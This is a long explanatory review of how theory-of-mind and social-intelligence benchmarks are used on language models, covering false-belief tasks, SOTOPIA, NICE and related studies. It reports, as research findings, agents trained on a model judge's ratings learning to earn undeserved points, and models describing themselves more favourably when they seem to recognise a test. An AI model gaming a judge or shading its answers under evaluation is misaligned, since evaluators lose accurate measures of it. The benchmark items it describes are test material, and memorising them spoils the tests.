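The Concordia contest put language models among other agents, but many tests of the models' social ability only ask them questions about people in short stories. A language model is a program trained on a huge collection of writing to continue text, so researchers can give it the written theory-of-mind tests that psychologists use with children and adults, and compare its score with people's. The comparison is fair only if the test measures the same ability in models and people.

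The test about a moved object is called a false-belief task. In one example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The correct answer is that John will look for the cat in the basket. In another version, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has read the label but can't see inside, and the question is what Sam believes is in the bag.

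The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, got 93% on false-belief tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) summarises Kosinski's argument that people should either accept the tests as valid and concede that the model has a theory of mind, or deny that it has one and re-examine the tests, including their use with people.

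### A battery of five tests

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave three models a wider set of tests:

- False belief: predict where a character will look for an object.
- Irony: decide whether a speaker means a remark ironically.
- Hinting: work out what a speaker wants from an indirect remark.
- Strange stories: explain why a character says or does something misleading, such as telling a lie.
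- Faux pas: recognise that a speaker has caused offence without knowing an important fact.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. Each model took every test in 15 separate chats, and 250 people took one test each. The table compares each model with the people.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
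| Irony | Above people | Below | Below |
| Hinting | Above people | No clear difference | Below |
| Strange stories | Above people | No clear difference | Below |
| Faux pas | Below people | Far below | Above |

The models rank in the reverse order on the faux pas test. In one of its stories, Jill has just put up new curtains, and a friend calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. The key question is whether the friend knew that the curtains were new, and the correct answer to such questions is always no. The GPT models usually answered that the story didn't give enough information, which was scored as incorrect. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

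Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered all of these questions correctly, so it could make the inference but had avoided committing to it.

However, a model that always answers "didn't know" would get full marks on both versions. To detect this, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories with three endings each. One ending suggested that the speaker knew the important fact, one suggested that the speaker didn't, and one gave no clue. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to fit the ending. LLaMA2-70B gave similar answers when the speaker seemed to know and when there was no clue, so its excellent score on the original test may reflect a bias towards answering "didn't know".

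Averaging the five tests would have made GPT-4's caution look like a weakness in understanding people and LLaMA2-70B's habit look like a strength. GPT-4 remained more cautious than people on the new stories. When the ending gave no clue, it expressed uncertainty in 42 of 90 responses (47%), compared with 28 of 303 (9%) for people.

The 15 chats with one program are like retesting one person 15 times rather than testing 15 people. They show how consistently that program answers, but they are little evidence of how models in general differ from people.

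### Results for newer models

These results are dated. GPT-4 was tested on the battery in 2023 and matched or beat people on four of the five tests, so the battery leaves little room to tell stronger models apart. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions about chains of mental states, such as what one person thinks another believes a third knows. GPT-4 reached adult level overall and beat adults on chains of six, but it was already an old model when the paper came out.

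More recent models vary widely when a test requires action. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can cause others to hold particular beliefs by planning and acting. Its statistics for false-belief tasks imply the following success rates:

| Test taker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% |
| People | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% |
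| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% |

The difference between people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is small enough to be due to chance, but the other differences are not. All four models date from 2025. Models from 2026 did slightly better than people on a test of social judgement in *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), though only 14 people took it. So frontier models can match or beat people on some social tests, but the result depends on the model and the task.

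### Test items in the training data

A model may do well on a test because the test was in its training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says GPT-4's training data probably included the theory-of-mind tasks from earlier studies. The model might then reproduce a published answer without working it out.

Strachan and colleagues checked for memorisation by writing new items for every test except irony, whose items were not in a public test. A model that had memorised the published items should do worse on the new ones. Only GPT-3.5 did worse, and only on faux pas, where its score on the published items was already close to zero. On the hinting test, both people and LLaMA2-70B did better on the new items, probably because these were easier.

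This is good evidence against simple memorisation on the hinting and strange stories tests, where a model has to write its own explanation. The evidence is weaker for false belief and faux pas, as Strachan and colleagues acknowledge, because the new items have the same structure as the old ones. A model trained on hundreds of stories about moved objects can recognise another one even if the object is now a set of keys instead of a cat.

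Publishing better items solves the problem only for a while. Ullman declined to provide a systematic set of altered stories, partly because developers could train a model on them. A pass would then not show whether the model could reason about beliefs. A common remedy is to keep most of a test secret. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) published only 112 of its 544 questions. Secrecy prevents a model from memorising the items, but the model can still learn the general pattern elsewhere.

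### Surface patterns and altered stories

Language models can pass a theory-of-mind test by relying on accidental regularities in it. Researchers often compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintentional movements. *ToMBench* (2024), a theory-of-mind benchmark, uses the horse's name for models that do this.

A test taker can pass the false-belief task by always choosing the place where the character left the object, without considering what the character saw. Strachan and colleagues included control stories in which the second character moves a different object, but the same rule works there too, because the first object is still where its owner left it.

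Ullman made small changes to Kosinski's stories that should make such a rule fail. He then measured the probability GPT-3.5 gave each possible next word after a phrase such as "She believes that the bag is full of". The table shows the probability of the wrong answer.

| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
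| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | First container | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | First container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | First container | 99% |

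Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably memorised the simple ones and never learned to multiply. Its average score of 99% would hide this.

The argument depends on the alterations being trivial for anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this assumption by giving similarly altered stories to 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as in Ullman's study, but people also failed on half of the alterations. If failing them shows that a model has no theory of mind, many adults would seem to lack one too.

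One explanation is that some stories are confusing. The story about Mark, for instance, adds that neither man knows what happened while they were away. A hurried reader may conclude that Mark doesn't know where the cat is, although he moved it before he left.

Altered versions of theory-of-mind stories also test knowledge of the physical world. Somebody who forgets that people can see through clear plastic will give the wrong answer even if they reason correctly about beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites evidence that many of the models' errors disappear when the story spells out what follows from such facts. This weakens the claim that the models can't reason about beliefs at all. It doesn't fully excuse the errors, because working out what another person can see is part of theory of mind, and children can do it.

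Models from late 2026 still make this kind of mistake, though apparently not often. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers (under 1% of all answers), the model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. But few of the questions were altered puzzles, and theory of mind wasn't one of the categories, so we can't tell from this figure how often current models would fail Ullman's stories.

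### Sensitivity to wording

A model's answer can also depend on details unrelated to the story. In an early version of his paper, Ullman reported that when the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate" to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating. He later found that his prompt had contained a double space. With a single space, "popcorn" became more likely than "chocolate", at 58% to 36%. But GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the sentence was about what Sam believed was in the bag.

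One answer to one version of a question is weak evidence of an ability. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions correctly four times each, so a single error in 16 answers counts as failure.

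Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and gets the fourth right on five of six tries. Its accuracy on a single try is 23/24, or about 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only 5 leave out the wrong answer. The family score is therefore 5/15, or about 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged only 86%. The gaps between models were also wider on the family score, which measures consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind on the family score. A model that failed one question usually answered the other three questions in that family correctly every time, so most failures were not due to a complete lack of a skill.

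The results do not show that models are less consistent than people. Four people each answered one question from each family, once, and were right 91% of the time on the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept. Someone with a 91% chance of answering each of four related questions correctly would get all four right only 69% of the time, if their errors were independent. The selection of questions also favoured people, because each question had to cause at least one error in a group of models, and at least three of the four people had to answer the family's original question correctly.

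To find out whether a model can track beliefs, a tester should vary the story, repeat each version, and report how often the model gets all of them right. Most theory-of-mind studies could use this method. People should take the same variants, since Strachan and colleagues' results show that people make mistakes on them too.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Even if a language model answered questions about other people's beliefs with perfect consistency, it might not act on those answers. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it. Psychologists who test people usually assume that someone who can predict a partner's behaviour will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue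 that this assumption is not justified for language models.

The main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move for 100 rounds. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Regret, the best possible player's reward minus the model's, measures how well the model adapts. The best player wins every round, while a player that chooses at random averages 0, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round.

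| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

LLAMA-2 predicted the opponent's next move almost perfectly but played hardly better than chance. Including the opponent's actual next move in the prompt did not fully solve the problem for a later model, LLAMA-3 70B, which still had a regret of 0.24.

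DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, a model trained to reason before it answers, showed the opposite pattern, playing very well against the unchanging opponent but predicting badly. Against an opponent that reacted to its moves, it did both badly, with a regret of 0.91. A test of prediction would rank LLAMA-2 far above it, but a test of play against the unchanging opponent would reverse the order.

The distinction resembles the one between the cognitive and behavioural components of social intelligence. Functional theory of mind is also close to Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition, because for a given partner, regret differs from reward only by a constant. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough for some uses, such as advising a person who makes the decision. Their title is too strong for those cases, but a high score on story questions is still weak evidence that a model will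 deal well with a partner.

Newer models are much better at adapting. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had GPT-5 and people play a version of rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents. The simplest didn't reason about the player, and the most sophisticated took into account what the player might expect it to do. GPT-5 did better than people against all three, and its results improved as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse.

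This is strong evidence that current models can adapt to a partner, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 understands opponents better than people do. People had three seconds for each move and had to remember the earlier ones, while GPT-5's prompt contained the history of the game. People also faced all three opponents in turn, but each run of GPT-5 faced only one. In a second game, where an employee decides whether to work while an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 and people earned about the same.

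### Different causes behind the same answer

Two test takers can get the same score in different ways. In a false-belief task, people have to suppress their own knowledge of where an object is. Strachan and colleagues suggest that this may not be difficult for a model that has no point of view of its own. If so, the task measures both self-control and reasoning about beliefs in people. In a model, it measures only reasoning about beliefs, or neither ability if the model answers by following a pattern.

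Ullman rejects Kosinski's dilemma because the same answers can have different causes in people and machines. He argues that a test can be valid for people even if a machine passes it without a theory of mind, because we know more about people than their answers. For example, children have seen far less text than a language model, so they are less likely to have learned the answers from similar stories.

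This is a good reason not to assume that a test that is valid for people is also valid for machines. But sceptics could also use it to dismiss any evidence. If no score could ever count in a machine's favour, a test would be pointless, so sceptics need to specify what else would persuade them.

Sohail and colleagues compared the strategies behind players' choices by fitting several mathematical models of decision-making to each player's moves. In rock-paper-scissors, the best model for people was one in which a player keeps revising an estimate of how deeply the opponent reasons. A different model of reasoning about opponents was best for GPT-5. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the best model for people fitted GPT-5's choices equally well before the researchers penalized models for complexity.

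In the game between employer and employee, the same model best fit the behaviour of both people and GPT-5. When Sohail and colleagues used it to simulate the game, it reproduced how often people switched between working and shirking. But it predicted that GPT-5 would switch on 43% of trials, and GPT-5 actually switched on 53%. So even when one model fits both best, it may describe people's behaviour more accurately than a machine's.

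Models may also recognise a test and change their answers. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a study in which models described themselves more favourably as they answered more questions.

### Testing measurement invariance between people and models

All these problems bear on whether the tests have measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between people and models are invalid without it. The usual check compares the factors, then the loadings, and finally the average scores of test takers with equal ability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) stresses that only the last step justifies comparing the averages of people and models.

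Suppose the expected score on a faux pas test is 0.5 + 0.2 × ability for people and 0.3 + 0.2 × ability for models. The loadings match, since one more unit of ability adds 0.2 in both groups. But a person with an ability of 1 would score 0.7, while a model with the same ability would score 0.5. Models could score lower because they answer more cautiously. Testers who compared only the average scores would conclude that people understand faux pas better, even though the two abilities are equal.

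Such a study would need many different models, because Sohail and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model varied too little to analyse individual differences. Models from the same developer also share much of their training, so a hundred models may provide less information than a hundred unrelated people. The items must also be hard enough, because if nearly everyone passes, as on Strachan and colleagues' false-belief test, the scores don't vary enough to correlate with anything. Even in people, scores on different theory-of-mind tests correlate only weakly, so there may be no common factor, and researchers may have to check each test separately.

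Some of the clearest results come from questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* reports that Dorner and colleagues (2023) gave a standard personality test to three models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and the five personality factors found in people did not fit their answers. Their answers were still often consistent with one another, so high reliability hid the problem.

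*GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues that compared 56 models with thousands of people on 29 questionnaires. Many questionnaires ask about a trait in both directions, with statements such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People's average scores on the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should be, but the models' were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of what the statement says, accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's. Average scores on such questionnaires, which mostly measure a trait in people, therefore mostly measure response bias in models.

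Theory-of-mind tests have correct answers, so they may be less vulnerable to this bias. But LLaMA2-70B's result on the faux pas test shows that a model can score high by habitually giving the same answer if that answer is always correct. GPT-4's result on that test is also informal evidence against invariance, because a change in wording that left the story intact raised its worst score to a perfect one.

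### Whether to adapt human tests or replace them

Researchers disagree about what to do next. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* recommends writing tests specifically for AI. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) instead gives human questionnaires to a varied set of models and looks for the dimensions on which they differ, without assuming that these match the dimensions found in people. This approach lets researchers compare models with one another, but not with people.

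A questionnaire designed for language models can still fail to predict their behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* used one with 25 models and found a gap between how the models described themselves and how they behaved.

Others consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval*, which measures cultural values, notes that a widely used index of these values fails the requirement even between groups of people from different countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. That defence is reasonable for an index that predicts something useful in every group, but it does not support the claim that a model has more of an ability than a person.

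An index has to predict outcomes, and tests designed for people can also fail to do this when given to language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some correlated negatively with it. A buyer who chose the model with the best score could have got one that behaved worse. None of these tests measured theory of mind, but researchers could check theory-of-mind batteries in the same way, by testing whether models with higher scores also negotiate, teach or cooperate better with people.

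Researchers can get one kind of evidence from models that they do not get from people. *A validity-guided workflow* notes that researchers can disable parts of a model whose internal workings are public and see how its answers change. If disabling one component lowered scores on false belief, hinting and faux pas tests but not on arithmetic and reading, this would be evidence that the three scores share a cause in that model. Researchers would still have to find out whether this holds for other models and whether anything similar happens in people.

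## Rating whole conversations: SOTOPIA

Questions about a story can show whether a language model understands people, but not how well it deals with them. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests this by having models hold conversations, with a judge rating each speaker on seven dimensions.

Each conversation, or episode, has two agents, which can be models or people. Each agent plays a character with a personality, an occupation and a secret, and has a private goal. Friends can see everything about each other's characters except the secrets, while strangers see nothing. The agents take turns to speak, gesture, act or stay silent, until one of them leaves or they reach 20 turns. GPT-4 wrote the 40 characters and 90 scenarios, and the researchers checked them. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

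### Selling a phone

In one episode, Zane is selling a new phone for $650, and Giselle, played by a person, wants to buy it. Zane's private target is $610 and Giselle's is $454. Each gets a bonus for beating their target and a penalty for missing it by a lot.

Zane asks for the full $650 and mentions a discount for buying several phones. Giselle wants only one, and points out that a shop would charge about the same and include a warranty. Zane comes down to $620 and says this is "slightly above my target price". Giselle then offers $400, arguing that a private buyer can't be sure where the phone came from or whether its parts are original.

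If Giselle offers $400, she can raise her offer and still pay less than $454. When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened at exactly its target price, so any concession put it over the target. Zane makes a different mistake by telling the buyer that $620 is more than the seller needs.

After the episode, a judge reads the conversation and scores each agent separately. The judge can be a person or a language model, and both get the same instructions.

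| Dimension | What the judge rates | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far the agent achieved its private goal | 0 to 10 |
| Believability | Whether it behaved naturally and in character | 0 to 10 |
| Knowledge | How much new and important information it gained | 0 to 10 |
| Relationship | Whether its relationship with the other agent got better or worse | −5 to 5 |
| Financial and material benefits | What it gained or lost | −5 to 5 |
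| Secrets | Whether it kept its secrets and hidden intentions | −10 to 0 |
| Social rules | Whether it broke norms or laws | −10 to 0 |

The overall score is the plain average of the seven, so it can range from −30/7 (about −4.3) to 40/7 (about 5.7).

Suppose Giselle gets the phone for $440 and scores 9 for the goal, 9 for believability, 3 for knowledge, 1 for financial benefit and 0 for the rest. Her overall score is the average, 22/7, or 3.14. If she got that price by inventing a rival offer, the judge might give her −3 for social rules, which would lower her overall score to 2.71. She would also get 2.71 if she were honest but paid more and scored 6 for the goal, with the other scores unchanged. A three-point penalty for lying therefore lowers the average by the same amount as a three-point drop in the goal score.

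The dimensions can also conflict. In another episode, a prisoner called Sasha tries to persuade a fellow inmate to confess, and begins by admitting to a cover-up for a brother. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that admitting a secret can build trust. It still lowers Sasha's score for secrets, even if it helps to persuade the listener.

Goal completion, unlike believability, is close to Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's idea of social intelligence as expected reward among other agents. Believability measures how convincingly an agent plays a part, and a brilliant negotiator may be a poor actor.

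### Effective weight

Each dimension has a stated weight of one seventh, but its influence on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary. If every agent gets the same score on a dimension, that dimension can't affect their order, whatever its weight. Effective weight is the share of the variance in the composite score that comes from one dimension:

effective weight = stated weight × covariance(dimension, composite) / variance(composite)

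The covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. If two uncorrelated dimensions have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, the variance of their sum is 3² + 0.5², or 9.25. The first dimension contributes 9/9.25 of that, about 97%, and the second contributes about 3%. If the two correlated at 0.3, the effective weights would be about 93% and 7%, because the second dimension would share some of the first one's variation.

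The table applies this formula to the average scores of the four models in the original study: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70b and MPT-30b. It also shows the averages of the models with the highest and lowest overall scores.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | MPT-30b | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62 | 4.10 | 35% |
| Believability | 9.28 | 6.17 | 32% |
| Knowledge | 3.73 | 2.11 | 16% |
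| Relationship | 1.94 | 0.58 | 13% |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.81 | 0.28 | 5% |
| Social rules | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.2% |
| Secrets | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.5% |

The scales for secrets and social rules are as wide as the one for goal completion, but the models almost always scored close to 0 on both, so together they had practically no influence on the ranking. Secrets had a slightly negative effective weight, because models with higher overall scores kept their secrets slightly less well. Believability accounts for nearly a third of the differences between models, so the ranking partly reflects how well a model stays in character.

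An agent with near-zero averages can still commit serious violations. If it scored −10 for social rules in one conversation out of a hundred, its average for social rules would fall by 0.1 and its overall score by only 0.014, whereas GPT-4's overall lead over GPT-3.5 was 0.38. A company choosing an agent to deal with customers would learn more from the worst conversations than from the average.

Testers could give the dimensions equal influence by standardising the scores, as long as the dimensions correlate about equally with one another. But a difference of 0.07 between two models' secrets scores, which may be due to chance, would then count as much as a difference of several points in goal completion. Reporting serious violations separately would be safer.

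Averaging the dimensions can also hide an important difference. On 20 hard tasks with human partners, people scored 6.15 for goal completion and GPT-4 scored 4.85, the only statistically significant difference on any dimension. But their overall scores work out at 2.72 and 2.59, which are nearly equal.

These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the seven-part average, though not always with the same scales. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) gives the financial scale as 0 to 10, which moves the possible range of the overall score to between −25/7 and 45/7. If a judge using that scale gave 5 to a conversation with no financial effect, its overall score would be 0.71 higher than on the original scale.

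### How well model judges agree with people

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of trained crowd workers on about 200 episodes, with two workers per episode. The first two columns below show how GPT-4's scores correlated with the workers' average when a model played the character and when a person did. The last column shows how often two workers chose the same fifth of the scale. It is calculated from the published kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance.

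| Dimension | Correlation, models playing | Correlation, people playing | Workers chose the same fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 51% |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 | 77% |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 33% |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 36% |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 49% |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | 80% |
| Secrets | 0.22 | Not given | 96% |

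GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human raters on goal completion but a poor one on knowledge and secrets. Its ratings correlated less with human ratings when the players were people rather than models on four of the six dimensions that had figures for both. A model judge that works for comparing models may therefore not work for comparing models with people.

For secrets, the workers agreed 96% of the time, but GPT-4's correlation with them was only 0.22. When nearly every conversation scores close to 0, raters almost always agree, and the correlation depends on a few unusual cases. *Sentipolis* (2026), a study of emotion in simulated characters, had the same problem. Its model judge agreed fairly well with linguists on believability, but violations of social rules were too rare for the agreement figures to be informative.

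As a judge, GPT-4 was also too lenient about broken rules and leaked secrets, which may partly explain why these dimensions had so little influence. But even when people did the scoring, these dimensions accounted for only about 4% of the overall gap between GPT-4 and Llama-2. More detailed instructions did not help. When the researchers described what each part of the scale meant, GPT-4's correlation with people on social rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59.

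A newer check uses games, where the rules determine who won. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 games, including bargaining, bluffing and finding hidden opponents. A model judge then scored the players on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. The judge gave the higher score to the player who had done better in 92.5% of comparisons between two players in the same game, counting the judge's ties as half.

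This shows that the judge's scores can track success, but the judge read whole games, which often show who won. It may have rated winners more favourably on every dimension, even those unrelated to winning.

The evidence for the secrets dimension is more encouraging. In games where players have something to hide, the judge's scores on this dimension correlated at 0.77 with a separate test of privacy and at 0.67 with a test of theory of mind, but at only about 0.1 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Campbell and Fiske looked for this pattern in tests of people, although ten models are too few for precise correlations. The secrets score may therefore be useful in situations that tempt agents to reveal secrets, even though it hardly affects SOTOPIA's average.

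### Training agents on the judge's scores

A judge's mistakes matter more when developers train agents to get high scores. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu et al., 2024) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, in two stages. The model first learned to imitate GPT-4 in conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion, then learned from its own highest-rated conversations. Both GPT-4 and people scored the trained model on 28 difficult conversations.

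| Agent | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| After both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4, as judge, rated the trained model almost as highly as GPT-4 itself. People saw a much larger gap, and the scores they gave rose by only a little over half as much as the judge's. One would expect this from selecting conversations by rating, because some get high ratings when the agent does well and others when the judge is too generous. A model that learns from both kinds gets better at the task and also at earning points it doesn't deserve. The sample is small, though, and even the improvement that people saw falls just short of statistical significance.

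In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by rating each remark for its contribution to the goal, the relationship and knowledge. They rescaled the three ratings to a common range and used their average as the reward. The trained agent's gains persisted with five different partners and five different judges. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent had not merely learned to exploit one judge.

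Their human ratings suggest a more cautious conclusion. Rewarding all three dimensions instead of the goal alone raised the model judge's goal score from 7.21 to 7.81, but human raters' scores rose only from 5.80 to 5.89. People did not rate the agent worse, so the training did no obvious harm, but most of the extra improvement appeared only in the model judge's scores. Agreement among five model judges is weak evidence of a real improvement if they share the same preferences.

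The experiment also casts doubt on whether the judge can separate the dimensions. Rewarding only the relationship produced a goal score of 7.24, about the same as rewarding only the goal. Good relationships may help agents get what they want, but the judge may also give friendly speakers higher marks for everything. Researchers can avoid model judges by asking people to vote for the better of two replies, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Social Arena*.

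### When one model plays both sides

Some simulations of social life use a single model to write the whole conversation. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, used SOTOPIA's scenarios to test whether this makes models look more skilled than they are. They compared three arrangements:

- Script: one model knows both characters' goals and secrets, and writes everything.
- Mind readers: two separate agents talk, but each can see the other's goals and secrets.
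- Agents: two separate agents talk, and each knows only its own side, as in SOTOPIA itself.

GPT-3.5 and another model, Mixtral, got significantly higher goal scores in the first two arrangements than in the third. In a task where two strangers try to discover a mutual friend, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through scripted conversations on average, compared with 39% for separate agents. The scripted characters appeared to guess the name, but the model writing their lines had already seen both lists of friends.

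In bargaining tasks, 94% of scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30% of conversations between separate agents. The mind readers knew the other side's target but still did significantly worse than the scripts, so this knowledge does not explain the whole gap. The single writer of a script can make both characters agree. A sale is also not always a success, because a seller can make one by accepting any price.

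Zhou, Su and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on scripts and tested it as a separate agent. It made a sale 93% of the time, but hardly improved at finding mutual friends. It seems to have learned to be agreeable, which raised its bargaining score, but not how to find out what somebody else knows.

SOTOPIA's usual scores do not have this flaw, because each agent has its own private information, but an agent's score does depend on its partner. When Llama-2 kept ignoring questions about mutual friends, its partner GPT-4 failed at the task too.

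### Adding communication barriers

SOTOPIA's agents usually express themselves clearly, and people often don't. In February 2026, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Veil*, adapted its scenarios so that one agent communicates badly and the other has to cope. They used three barriers:

- Semantic vagueness: the agent uses words like "it" and "that thing" without making clear what they refer to.
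- Sociocultural mismatch: the agent is indirect in ways the other may misread, for example saying "we'll think about it" to mean no.
- Emotional interference: the agent expresses strong feelings instead of giving the information needed.

GPT-4o-mini always played the difficult agent. The agents under test were GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. All four are small, although the paper calls them frontier models. There were 720 episodes, 180 for each barrier and 180 without one. GPT-4o judged the episodes on several of SOTOPIA's dimensions and on new ones, including mutual understanding. The table shows the averages for the four models.

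| | No barrier | Vagueness | Sociocultural mismatch | Emotional interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion (0 to 10) | 7.41 | 5.58 | 5.71 | 5.42 |
| Relationship (−5 to 5) | 3.14 | 1.85 | 2.08 | 1.57 |
| Mutual understanding (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 1.81 | 2.43 | 2.06 |

Goal completion fell by about a quarter under every barrier. Emotional interference halved the relationship score, and vagueness lowered mutual understanding the most, from 4.21 to 1.81. Xuan and colleagues report this as a 58% drop, but the scale starts at 1, so the score fell three-quarters of the way to the minimum.

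The judge's scores for mutual understanding correlated at 0.79 with people's. This is high partly because conversations with a barrier are easy to tell from those without. People's scores averaged 3.84 when there was no barrier and between 1.71 and 2.25 when there was one, so a judge that scored conversations only on whether a barrier was present would still agree with people considerably.

Telling the models to ask clarifying questions and check their understanding hardly helped. With a vague partner, Qwen2.5-7B's score for mutual understanding went from 1.91 to 1.90. Training it on successful conversations raised the score to 2.15, still far below the 4.45 it got without a barrier.

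These results may make the models look less capable than they are. The difficult agent's instructions include ways to block understanding that even a very skilled partner couldn't overcome, such as refusing to confirm what it meant. Testing people with the same difficult agent would show how much of the drop a socially skilled partner could avoid.

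## Expert weights and human votes: NICE and SocialArena

In SOTOPIA, every dimension has the same stated weight, and a language model usually gives the scores. For the NICE benchmark, released in May 2026, experts instead decided how much each social ability should count. For SocialArena, a benchmark released that October, paid annotators voted on which of two models had written the better reply, and these votes determined the ranking.

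### How NICE sets its weights

NICE has 137 items, all in Chinese and written by people. Each item describes a situation and offers three responses, which the test taker ranks from best to worst. An answer counts as correct only if the whole order matches the one the experts chose, so guessing succeeds one time in six. In April 2026, Qi and colleagues gave the items to five models and also tested 14 native Chinese speakers who had been to university.

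The items cover 11 dimensions of social intelligence. Experts compared the dimensions in pairs to weight them, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Suppose an expert considers understanding people twice as important as communication and six times as important as morality. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% fit both judgements and imply that communication is three times as important as morality. If the expert gives a very different answer when comparing those two directly, the judgements conflict and the consistency ratio rises. Nine experts made the comparisons, and Qi and colleagues used the judgements of the seven whose ratio was below 0.1.

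The table shows the resulting weights and the average percentage of correct answers.

| Dimension | Weight | Items | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social perception | 14% | 12 | 79% | 67% |
| Social understanding and insight | 22% | 12 | 81% | 82% |
| Communication | 16% | 12 | 43% | 52% |
| Emotional utilization | 11% | 12 | 96% | 83% |
| Relationship management | 5% | 13 | 85% | 85% |
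| Self-consistency | 5% | 12 | 72% | 58% |
| Observational imitation | 8% | 12 | 64% | 61% |
| Adaptive learning | 8% | 12 | 79% | 68% |
| Sociocultural intelligence | 4% | 12 | 67% | 71% |
| Social responsibility | 4% | 12 | 90% | 73% |
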